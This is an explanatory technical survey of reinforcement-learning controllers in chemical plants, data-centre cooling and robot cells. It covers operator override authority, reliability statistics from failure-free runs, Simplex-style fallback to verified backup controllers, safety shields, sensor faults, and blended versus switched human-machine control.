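Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP agents control the acid gas removal unit at the Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the oil company Aramco. Such a unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so that it can be reused. The agents' tasks are connected in a way that the two valves at Yokkaichi are not, because circulating more amine in one part of the unit gives another part more to heat.

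Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them section by section in three phases until they controlled the unit's core process. It reports a 10 to 15% reduction in amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, a more stable process and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. These are initial results, and the detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced them. The announcement doesn't give the number of agents, the measurement period or the baseline. It includes a welcoming statement from an Aramco executive, who gives no figures for the benefits, and apparently no technical paper on the system has appeared.

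It is also unclear whether the agents learned to work together, as in multi-agent reinforcement learning, or learned separately and simply run side by side. The announcement calls them coordinated. Gopalakrishnan describes them in the same interview as complementing each other and "working independently".

### Who can stop the controllers

The two plants differ greatly in how much is public about authority.

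| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch learned control off | The operators | Not public |
| Limits on its commands | Rule-based limits, values not public | Not public |
| Alarms and interlocks | The existing ones stayed active | The control system's existing safety functions, without details |
| Operators' work meanwhile | Monitoring from the control room | Not public |
| Manual interventions | None in the 35 days, no count since | Fewer than before, no number |
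| Separate switches | One controller moves both valves | Not public |

At Yokkaichi, the right to stop the controller was less simple in practice than the table suggests. One of the production staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because they were nervous about it moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Since nobody took over, the operators evidently let it run each time.

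The operators could override the controller but did not feel free to do so without asking. The 30-day target also gave everyone a reason to keep the trial going. The calls may well have been false alarms, and the staff say operators are now comfortable with the controller. But there were no takeovers partly because of the terms of the trial, and a count of the calls would have been more informative. An operator who sees an unfamiliar valve movement cannot quickly tell whether it is a good move or a fault. In routine operation, it would be better to let operators stop the controller first and discuss it afterwards, since an unnecessary stop only uses some steam and requires some manual work.

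Returning to manual control may become harder over the years, because operators who joined the plant after 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift. ENEOS has not said whether it has them practise. If a new version of the policy performs poorly, the staff plan to go back to the previous version, but this would not help if a computer failed or a connection broke.

The companies planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctions, but they have not published the plan. The controller communicates with the plant's control system through OPC, a standard interface for industrial data. The companies have not said publicly whether the valves stay where they are when that connection fails, or what alerts the operator. They also have not described an automatic fallback, like the one Google built for its cooling plants, for a policy that is running but controlling the plant poorly.

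The most important missing information about Fadhili is whether operators can switch off each agent separately. Suppose one agent sets the flow of amine and another sets the steam that heats it. If an operator distrusts the first agent, switches it off and doubles the flow, the second may never have encountered the resulting pattern in training, as on the assembly line. Four agents have 16 combinations of on and off, and the plant would need to test each one it permits, which is fairly easy with a simulator.

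The phased introduction suggests that at least some combinations worked, because learned control ran in some sections before others. However, Yokogawa may have retrained the earlier agents after adding the later ones. A single switch for all the agents would avoid the untested combinations, but operators would have to take over the whole unit at once, perhaps during a disturbance. A plant could reasonably offer both a single switch and a separate switch for each agent that it has tested alone.

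### What a run without failures proves

One of the staff at Yokkaichi puts the reliability of the current model at 100%. The record supports a much weaker claim. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

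Any higher rate would make the clean run still less likely. The bound falls slowly as the hours add up.

| Time without a failure | Hours | Upper bound per hour | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| 4 years | 35,040 | 0.000086 | 16 months |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 11 years |

A controller that failed every 12 days on average would therefore still have a 5% chance of completing the 35-day run without a failure. That failure rate is an upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the run alone is not enough evidence of that.

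In the 35 days there were no takeovers and no off-specification product, so the bound applies to both. It also applies to dangerous failures, provided that any such failure would have led to a takeover or off-specification product. Dangerous failures should be much rarer than off-specification product, but a run with neither cannot show how much rarer.

A constant failure rate is a generous assumption for a learned policy. An electronic component may fail at random on any day, but a policy fails when it meets a situation that it handles wrongly, and it may fail in the same way every time that situation returns. The January run could not test the policy in summer heat, and four good years cannot test it on a feedstock that the plant has never bought. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts with each new version of the policy and each major change to the plant. Because of the doubt about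 the April 2022 version, the 840 hours cannot simply be added to the later ones.

Safety engineers express the reliability they require of a protective function as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. For functions that work continuously, the lowest, SIL 1, requires an average rate of dangerous failures below 0.00001 per hour, and each further level divides the limit by ten. Demonstrating SIL 1 by trouble-free operation alone would take about 300,000 hours. The 35-day run is about 1/360 of that, and a full year would be about 1/34. Thirty-four identical columns could collect the hours within a year, but every FKDPP project trains a policy for its own process, so the hours from different plants can't simply be pooled. Simulators can accumulate hours much faster, but those hours are useful evidence only if the simulator models rare events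 accurately.

Developers of ordinary safety software can't show that it is reliable by running it for decades either, so they rely on a precise specification, a simple design and reviews of every line of code. A learned policy offers much less to review, because nobody wrote its rule for acting. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on such a controller to prevent an accident, for example by removing a high-level shutdown because the policy has always kept the level within range.

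### Using the controller behind independent protection

None of this rules out letting a learned controller operate the valves, since ordinary control systems aren't safety functions either. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour for a control system that doesn't meet the standard, however well its PID loops have performed. A separate protective system provides the remaining risk reduction. Sakura describes the same principle at Yokkaichi, where "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

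The arithmetic shows how much a separate barrier adds. Suppose that an accident requires two things: the controller drives the column into a dangerous state, and the interlock then fails to act. After four clean years, the upper bound for the first is 3/4, or 0.75 times a year. If the interlock fails once in 100 demands, the bound for accidents is

0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 per year

or one in about 133 years. The plant reaches this figure without assuming anything about the quality of the policy beyond its record. The interlock also has a much easier job than the policy. It only has to recognise a level that is too high and close a valve, and technicians can test it by simulating that condition.

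After 35 days, the same calculation gives about 0.3 accidents a year, an estimate no plant would accept. A short trial is therefore weak evidence even with a good interlock, and a plant has to rely more on the earlier checks. At Yokkaichi these were the replay of past data, the six months in which operators entered the commands, and the limits on what the policy could command.

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the controller and the interlock fail independently. If both read the same level sensor and it sticks at a normal value, the controller may keep filling the column while the interlock does not trip. The interlock needs its own sensor, logic and means of closing the valve, and the controller must not be able to change the interlock's settings. Yokogawa states that the control system at Yokkaichi works with emergency shutdown devices, but the companies have not published which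 sensors or valves the two share.

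## Automatic fallback to a conventional controller: Simplex and Google's cooling plants

An interlock acts late, usually by stopping part of the process. Most manufacturers would rather switch from a failing learned controller to a conventional one earlier and keep producing. Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives a rule for when to switch.

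Simplex was first used to upgrade control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wrote about industrial computers long before factories used learned controllers. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated Simplex for a chip-making process that coats wafers with thin films. In both cases, engineers want to run a new controller that may contain undiscovered errors.

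### Two controllers and a decision module

Simplex has a high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, and a simple backup that engineers have verified. A decision module, also verified, selects which one controls the plant. Sha set out the reasoning in a 2001 article and restated it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), which starts with the example of sorting a list. Suppose a fast sorting program might contain errors and a slow one is proven correct. The computer can run the fast program, check that the result is in order, and use the slow program if it isn't or if the fast one takes too long.

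A valve command is harder to check, because nobody may know the correct command and a bad one can't be undone. The decision module therefore checks only whether the command would leave the plant in a state the backup can still handle. It accepts any command that passes, even a poor one, and rejects the rest. Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747, can stabilise.

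*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the same job as the controller it replaces. This matters for plants like Yokkaichi, where conventional control could not run the column well. A simple controller might still bring such a column to a safe condition and keep it there until an operator takes over, although ENEOS has not said whether one could.

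Sha lists human operators, along with complex software, among the components that nobody can verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) likewise allows the main controller to be a human pilot. A factory could put the same decision module between its operators' commands and its equipment. Operators could then always override the learned controller, and the module would override either of them only when a command was about to take the plant into a state from which the backup controller could not recover it.

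### The latest safe moment to switch

Switching to the backup when the plant reaches the limit is too late. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo compares this to braking just before the car hits the wall. The decision module needs a definition of the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup can keep the plant safe from then on.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state one time step after action a in state s, and let β(s) be the backup's action in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

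- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

The second condition means that the plant never leaves R while the backup is in control. If the learned controller proposes action a in state s, the decision module must switch to the backup whenever

f(s, a) is not in R

For a small rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can, R consists of the states in which the braking distance, v²/(2 × maximum deceleration), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

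Suppose a tank's level must stay below 100 units and can rise by at most 4 units a minute. The decision module checks it once a minute, and the backup needs 3 minutes to stop a rise. In those 3 minutes the level can go up by 12, so the backup has to start below 88. The level can also rise by 4 between two checks, so the module has to switch at

100 − 4 × (3 + 1) = 84

In the worst case, a check finds the level at 83.9 and leaves the learned controller in charge. The next check finds 87.9 and starts the backup, which stops the rise at 99.9.

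R depends on how far open the inlet is, as well as on the level. A level of 95 is still recoverable if the backup has been closing the inlet for two minutes and needs only one more minute to finish. The figure of 88 applies while the learned controller is in charge and the inlet may be fully open.

The rule assumes the fastest possible rise, whatever the learned controller proposes. Phan and colleagues also describe a less cautious method, which simulates the proposed action for one time step and checks whether the result is in R. If a command can raise the level by only 1 unit in the next minute, the module could accept it at levels up to almost 87. This keeps the learned controller in charge longer, but safety then also depends on the simulation.

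### Which hazards can wait for a person

If an operator has to stop the rise instead of the backup, and needs 10 minutes from the call, the call must come at

100 − 4 × (10 + 1) = 56

A tank that normally runs at 60 would trigger calls to the operator all the time. Repeating the calculation for other rates of rise shows at which rates a person can replace the backup.

| Fastest rise per minute | Backup must take over by | Operator must be called by |
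|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 96 | 89 |
| 4 | 84 | 56 |
| 10 | 60 | No level is early enough |

A hazard can be left to a person if they can notice it and act before the plant reaches its limit, even when the plant deteriorates from its normal state as fast as it can. If the tank starts at a level of 60 and rises 4 units a minute, it reaches 100 in 10 minutes. Up to one minute passes before the next check, so the operator must be able to notice and act within the remaining 9.

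This calculation also has to use the operator's worst-case response time. An operator who usually responds in 4 minutes may take 15 when three other alarms are sounding. The ten minutes used above is an assumption, and experiments in control rooms give a better idea of real response times.

The plant can still involve the operator in a fast hazard, as long as safety doesn't depend on the operator's response. An alarm at 72 would give the operator at least three minutes before the backup takes over, and usually longer, because the level rarely rises at full speed. The operator may find a blocked drain and fix it without switching control. If nobody responds, the backup takes over and prevents an overflow.

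### Returning control to the learned controller

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is safe, but wasteful if a brief disturbance caused the switch. Later versions, including the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), let the decision module switch in both directions.

If the module returned control to the learned controller as soon as the level fell below 84, the same policy might push the level straight back up. Control would then alternate every few minutes. Each switch can disturb the process, even with bumpless transfer, and operators may lose track of who is in charge.

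One remedy is to use separate thresholds for leaving and returning. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, measure the margin h between the current state and the edge of the recoverable set. With λ as the largest loss of margin in one time step, their rule is:

- switch to the backup when h < λ
- return to the learned controller when h > mλ, where m is greater than 1

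For the tank, h is 88 minus the level, and λ is 4. With m = 5, the backup takes over at about 84 and keeps control until the level is below 68. Even if the level then rises at full speed, at least five minutes pass before the next switch.

Phan and colleagues also tested simulating the plant under the learned controller for some time ahead and returning control only if no new fallback would occur in that period. Unlike a threshold, this accounts for what the learned controller would do next. The exact length of the period made little difference in their experiments.

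A minimum holding time is even simpler. The backup might keep control for at least 30 minutes, whatever the level. The five-step wait on Huang and colleagues' assembly line works this way. The holding time must apply only to the return to the learned controller. Keeping the learned controller in charge for a minimum time would be dangerous, because it could block a fallback the plant needs.

These remedies slow the alternation but don't correct a policy that repeats the same mistake. With the thresholds above, control of the tank could still switch many times in a shift. A plant could count the fallbacks and, after the third in a shift, require a person to re-enable the learned controller.

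Phan and colleagues instead retrain the policy while the backup is in control. The policy proposes actions in shadow mode, a simulation predicts where each would have led, and the training penalises those that would have taken the system outside the recoverable set. Retraining may well reduce the number of fallbacks, but it restarts the count of trouble-free hours.

How a policy learns from rejected actions can affect whether it acts safely without the backup. Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, in two ways. In one, the backup's action replaced every unrecoverable action, and the policy learned from the replacement. In the other, the policy received a penalty for the unrecoverable action itself. When tested without correction from 1,000 random starting positions, the policies trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable action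 in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. The pendulum is a small problem, but a factory policy whose mistakes were always corrected in training may also depend on the correction.

### Shields for one agent and for several

A shield removes unsafe actions from the learned controller's options and lets it choose among the rest, as the filter does in Yeganeh and colleagues' simulated chip factory. The learned controller stays in control, so there is no handover and no risk of control switching back and forth. The plant still needs a backup in case no safe action is left.

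*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a shield with formal safety guarantees during both training and operation. The guarantee during training is valuable if a plant has no good simulator and has to train the system on real equipment. The shield requires knowing the *safety dynamics*, meaning how likely each action is to lead towards an unsafe state.

With several agents, whether an action is safe can depend on what the others do. Suppose two ovens share a power source that can supply another 10 kilowatts. One oven can safely draw 8 more only if the other adds no more than 2. A central shield could check both commands together, but it would need fast communication with every agent.

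Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by giving each agent its own backup controller and decision module and dividing every shared limit equally. Each oven may then add up to 5 kilowatts without coordinating with the other. It may not add 8 kilowatts even when the other oven is idle, so the plant loses some performance.

They prove that the whole system stays safe, whichever agents are on backup, if it starts in a recoverable state and every agent follows the design. This would partly answer the question about switching off single agents at Fadhili. However, the proof covers only safety, not how well the remaining learned agents perform, and it assumes that agents sense their neighbours accurately.

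*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests shields on agents that each see only part of the situation and must reach targets without colliding. The better of two shields prevented all collisions, and the agents still reached their targets at a high rate. This is promising for vehicles on a factory floor, but a rule against collisions does not cover a production line's slower hazards, such as a buffer that fills up over an hour.

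### Safeguards in Google's data centres

Google's cooling controllers run pumps, chillers and cooling towers in data centres, much like those in a factory, and their safeguards are unusually well documented. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the next version controlled the equipment directly.

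*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's system works. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and those that break the operators' limits. It then sends the best remaining action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks the action again, against its own limits.

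If the AI system violates the safety constraints, control switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators' commands take priority over the AI's, and operators can leave AI control at any time, in which case the local rules take over. Google also kept the controller within a narrow operating range at first, accepting smaller savings.

Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. A comparison with the past can't separate the controller's effect from that of other changes in the data centres, so the 30% figure is weaker evidence than a result from a test that alternates between two controllers.

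### The two commercial cooling plants

Google and DeepMind ran such a test with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the test at the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The conventional controller at each site was a set of handwritten rules called the sequence of operations. Every five minutes, the learned controller chose up to twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

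It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The system can guarantee the first kind, because it simply never proposes a forbidden setting. The second kind depends on predictions. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predict each constrained measurement over the next 15 minutes. The controller keeps an action only if

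average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water temperature may not exceed 45°F and the networks' average prediction for an action is 44.3°F. The controller adds the standard deviation of their predictions to this average. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the action passes. If it is 1°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the controller discards the action. It checks up to 100,000 candidate actions this way and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions, it instead tries a promising but uncertain action to learn more.

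The networks can agree and still be wrong. Early models often ignored the actions and predicted from the state of the plant alone, because the handwritten rules had rarely varied their settings and the data therefore contained little about the effect of a change. Ten such networks might agree closely on a useless prediction. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They made this test the main criterion for releasing a new model.

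The handwritten rules had control by default. The learned controller could take over only after the building operator had flipped a switch, and lost control again in any of these cases:

- It violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
- It found no permitted action, because of a software fault or because constraints conflicted.
- Google's team or the building-management provider was uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off.

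After a manual exit, Trane had to flip the switch again before learned control could resume. This prevents rapid switching between controllers, as does the "no return" option for a control loop.

The condition for violated constraints differs from Simplex because it switches control after a breach rather than before. This is reasonable if the constraint is well inside the real limit. Chilled water that is slightly too warm makes a building a little less comfortable, and the operators accepted small violations. The same rule would be wrong for the tank if the constraint were set at 100, where the tank overflows.

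The handwritten rules weren't a verified backup either. They also violated some of the constraints, partly because the team had set certain limits too tightly. Several times, the rules took actions that the learned controller would also have chosen but was not allowed to. In some cycles, conflicting constraints left no permitted action. Some exits were therefore due more to the list of constraints than to the policy, and the team used them to correct the list. Luo and colleagues don't report how many exits there were or how many had each cause, which would have helped anyone designing a fallback.

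The plants also had a minimum holding time for equipment, so a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off required predicting whether the others would provide enough cooling for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team used separate handwritten rules for this decision and left faster decisions to the learned controller.

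### How much energy the controller saved

The learned controller and the handwritten rules alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outside temperature and cooling demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that energy use was 13% lower at the commercial building and 9% lower at the university with the learned controller.

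The team had improved the handwritten rules before the test, so the savings compared with an average plant might be larger. But the test took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand. The savings over a whole year could therefore be smaller, especially in a hot climate.

Luo and colleagues discarded the data from the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes the efficiency lost in switching. With one handover a day, the discarded hours are about 8% of the total. A plant that falls back several times a day would spend much more of its time in these two-hour periods, and the test doesn't show how efficiently it would run during them.

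Google does not appear to have published a longer test in comparable detail since 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the commercial plants as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a primary source that establishes it. However, Luo and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which seems fairly good evidence that the earlier system used reinforcement learning too. Both systems predict the results of many actions and search for the best, so the disagreement may be mostly about whether to call this method reinforcement learning.

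Other groups have also tested learned cooling controllers. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14 to 21% from one in a working data centre, as cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first imitates existing control and then has its unsafe actions corrected before they reach the equipment. It caused far fewer temperature violations than one that only received penalties in training. The pendulum researchers removed the correction before their test, which would explain why their result appears to conflict with this one. Together, the results suggest using penalties in training and keeping the correction in place during operation.

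Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would achieve.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they hold only if the plant behaves as the engineers assumed and the sensors report its state correctly. Sha accepts the first part in *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), which states that physical damage can change the plant so much that the original recoverable set is no longer valid.

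Suppose a valve on a second pipe starts to leak into the tank, so that the level rises by 6 units a minute instead of 4. From 60, the checks find 66, 72, 78 and 84, and the backup takes over at 84 as planned. If it still needs 3 minutes, the level reaches

84 + 3 × 6 = 102

and the tank overflows, although every component did what its designers intended.

Wang and colleagues add a second trigger, a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model. In the tank, it would detect at the first check that the level had risen by 6, when the maximum should be 4. The backup would take over at 66, and the level would peak at 84. The monitor helps only if there is enough room left when the fault begins. If the leak started when the level was 80, the level would be 86 at the first check and would reach 104.

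A wider margin also protects against this. If the engineers had allowed for a rise of 6 from the start, the switching level would have been 76. It is safer to base the margin on the equipment's limits, such as the largest flow that all the pipes together can carry, than on the fastest rise in last year's records. Some plants have no good model to start from. According to Foo, engineers may have to determine the recoverable region of a chemical process by experiment.

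Another approach is to learn the model and allow for its errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and builds a shield that is safe even for the worst values in those ranges. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield can permit more actions. The guarantee holds with high confidence for the plant that produced the samples, so samples taken before the leak don't guarantee safety for the tank after it.

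*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops another assumption, that engineers have verified the backup in advance, and relies on checks during operation instead. This could help plants whose only backup is complicated.

Faulty sensors are harder to handle. A stuck level sensor can disable the decision module just as it can disable an interlock, and Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that sensors and actuators don't fail. Software can catch some faults by checking for missing or implausible readings, or by comparing the change in level with the measured flow in and out. Luo and colleagues' system ran such checks, but people found other faults only by watching the controller closely or noticing that it had lost control.

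A slowly drifting sensor is harder to spot than a stuck one. In one of the cooling plants, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, so that the supply sensor read 45°F, the highest value allowed. If the supply sensor had been faulty and read 2°F too low, the water would have been too warm while the constraint appeared to be met. The action filter and the automatic exit would both have relied on the same wrong reading.

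## Robot cells that change between automatic and human-led work

In the cooling plants, people and controllers took turns. In a robot cell, a workstation built around one or more robot arms, a person and a robot may handle the same part at the same moment, so they can also control the work together. A person and a computer *share* control if they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it if they work on the task at different times. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). Blending is a form of sharing in which software combines both commands into one. Engineers usually call trading "switching", and *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats it as the special case of blending in which one side has all the weight.

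### Blending according to uncertainty

Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, designed a blending rule for work such as drilling in aircraft production, with support from Boeing. The robot follows a path planned for where the hole should be, but the real part may differ from the drawing. The position sent to the robot is

q_ref = αq_m + (1 − α)q_h

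Here q_m is the position on the machine's path, q_h is the position the operator indicates with a handle, and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. The share depends on the probability P(E) that the automation fails:

α = 1 − P(E)

In their case, the failure is that the tool meets the surface earlier than planned. If the true height of the surface follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the tool is a distance d above the expected height, the rule becomes

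α = ½[1 + erf(d / (σ√2))]

The right-hand side is the probability that the real surface is still below the tool. With σ = 10 mm, the machine contributes 98% of the command at 20 mm above the expected surface, 84% at 10 mm and 50% at the surface itself. Many other blending rules instead give the machine more weight near the goal, because by then it can predict more confidently where the operator is heading.

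Owan and colleagues say the machine's share of control falls towards zero near the hole, but their formula puts it below one half only when the tool is deeper than the expected surface. If the hole is also 30 mm to one side, an operator with an equal share would have to move the handle 60 mm sideways to bring the tool over it.

The handle also pulls the operator's hand towards the machine's path, like a spring whose stiffness rises with α. At 30 mm off the path, the pull is about 2.3 newtons when the machine has full control and 0.3 newtons when it has none. Operators can feel how much authority they have, so mode confusion should be less likely. When the operator's and machine's commands differed greatly near the surface, α began to jump back and forth. A filter that smooths changes over about 0.08 seconds stopped this.

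In the experiment, a robot arm had to put a peg, standing in for a drill bit, into a hole. The researchers shifted the hole sideways in seven steps from 0 to 30 mm and made ten runs at each step, both with and without the operator.

| | Automation alone | Blended control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 70 | 70 |
| Largest sideways error tolerated | 6 mm | 30 mm, the largest tested |
| Average time | 4.52 s | 5.79 s |
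| Standard deviation of the time | 0.18 s | 0.93 s |

Beyond 6 mm, the automation alone failed more often than it succeeded, while blended control succeeded every time. But a single experienced user with a camera view of the hole made all 70 blended runs, whereas the automation alone followed the same path each time without seeing the hole. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of having someone who can see the hole. To show the value of blending, the researchers would have needed runs in which the operator steered alone or took over completely near the surface. They later studied switching in *Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (2017).

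The rule's extension to several independent kinds of failure also needs correcting before reuse. It sets α to 1 minus the *product* of their probabilities. With two failures that each have a 50% chance, this gives the machine a share of 75%, more than it would have with either failure alone. Setting the share to the probability that neither occurs, 0.5 × 0.5 or 25%, would fit the original idea much better. The experiment involved only one kind of failure, so the mistake does not affect its results.

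### When the average is worse than either command

Suppose a clamp 60 mm wide stands in the tool's way. The operator steers 50 mm to the left of its centre and the machine's path runs 50 mm to the right, so both would clear it by 20 mm. With equal shares, the blended position is

0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 50 = 0

which is the middle of the clamp. The tool hits the clamp at any machine share between 20% and 80%. Switching avoids the collision if it happens before the tool reaches the clamp, because the tool then follows one path or the other.

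Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes the same failure for remotely steered robots and adds that it can be very hard to predict. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) attributes the problem to software that plans the machine's path without regard to the operator and combines it with the operator's input only afterwards. Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths for both the machine and the operator and chooses the most probable combination. If the machine's second-best path also passed the clamp on the left, the operator's steering would determine which path was chosen. Trautman supports this method with theorems and thought experiments rather than factory tests.

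A simpler remedy is to check the blended command before the robot carries it out. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) added a filter that follows the blended command as closely as possible while limiting how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. Ten people steered a simulated arm through clutter in virtual reality. They tended to have more collisions with unfiltered blending than when steering alone. The filter reduced collisions during blending, but there were fewest when people steered with the filter and no blending. Ratings of workload and control did not differ significantly, though ten people may be too few to show a difference. The filter can't settle the disagreement at the clamp, and the tool might stop in front of it.

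### A planner that stops and resumes

Switching avoids the averaging problem, but the robot then has to resume work that a person has changed. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, working at NASA in the 1990s, described in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* how the robot has no record of what the person moved or finished while controlling it.

Ma, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aware Reactive Task Planning of Sequential Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, built a planner for this situation. The cell normally runs in a fully automatic mode and changes to a human-aware mode when someone steps in. The planner divides the work into subtasks, each of which involves one robot handling one object once, for example to pick up a block and place it. Every subtask has three phases, and a distance shows whether each is complete:

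- *Approach* ends when the robot reaches the object.
- *Manipulate* ends when the object reaches its target.
- *Leave* ends when the robot is back at its home position.

The progress monitor is a list with one entry for each phase, so five blocks need 15 entries. The entry for the phase the robot should currently carry out is 1, and all others are 0. A subtask becomes active when the previous subtask's object is at its target but its own object is not. The monitor therefore depends on where the objects are, regardless of who moved them. If a person places block 2, the robot goes on to block 3. If the person later removes block 2, its subtask becomes active again.

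Each robot has its own trigger signal, h, which puts it into human-aware mode when a person is moving or when the person's actions bring the robot's current subtask closer to completion. In one test, a person stood still and held an object in place for one arm while the other arm kept working. Both arms got stuck under a simpler rule that paused every robot whenever a person was present. A factory would still need a separate, certified way to stop the arms, because a motionless person can start moving at any moment and the planner detects people with MediaPipe, a general-purpose vision program.

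When the trigger returns to 0, the planner uses four yes-or-no observations to choose the phase in which the interrupted robot resumes.

| Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Object not at its target, robot not holding it | Approaches it |
| Object not at its target, only the robot holding it | Continues moving it |
| Object not at its target, person and robot both holding it | Lets go and leaves |
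| Object at its target | Leaves |
| Earlier subtask undone, robot holding an object | Takes the object back to where it picked it up, then redoes the earlier subtask |
| Earlier subtask undone, robot holding nothing | Leaves, then redoes the earlier subtask |

Ma and colleagues tested 13 interventions in three tasks: stacking blocks with one arm, assembling blocks on a bar with two arms, and packing a long elastic object into a box with two arms. They also compared the full set of rules with versions that use only two or three of the observations. In 15 of the 20 decisions by individual robots that they report, the simplest version chose the same phase as the full one. In the other five, the person had either taken hold of the object the robot was carrying or undone an earlier step. In one of these, the person had moved a support away, and a robot without the full rules still tried to place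 a block on it, so the block fell.

These tests demonstrate that the rules work as designed. Ma and colleagues report no success rates, number of participants or comparison of working times. They wrote the rules by hand, so the tests provide little evidence about switching rules learned from data. The person always has priority, and the gripper opens when they take hold of an object the robot is carrying. An accidental touch could presumably open it too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a robot shouldn't release an object too heavy for the person to hold, and propose adding weight and volume to the rules.

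### The case for keeping both in control

Most of the evidence on how people cope with blended and switched control comes from driving. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* that earlier studies handed the car back instantly and found that drivers needed time to stabilise it. Trautman describes a distracted driver who looks up, wrongly expects a crash and jerks the wheel. Under switched control, the car follows the jerk. An operator who grabs a robot's handle in alarm could cause the same problem, and blending the operator's command with the robot's would soften the movement.

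Blending also keeps people involved, so they are more likely to notice when the automation reaches its limits. De Winter and colleagues disagree with one another about whether this is reason enough to prefer blending, and they found only a few studies that compared it directly with switching. They do agree that switching works better in simple environments and blending in moderately complex ones. By that standard, a cell where every part sits in a fixed position should use switching, while drilling into parts whose position varies might justify blending.

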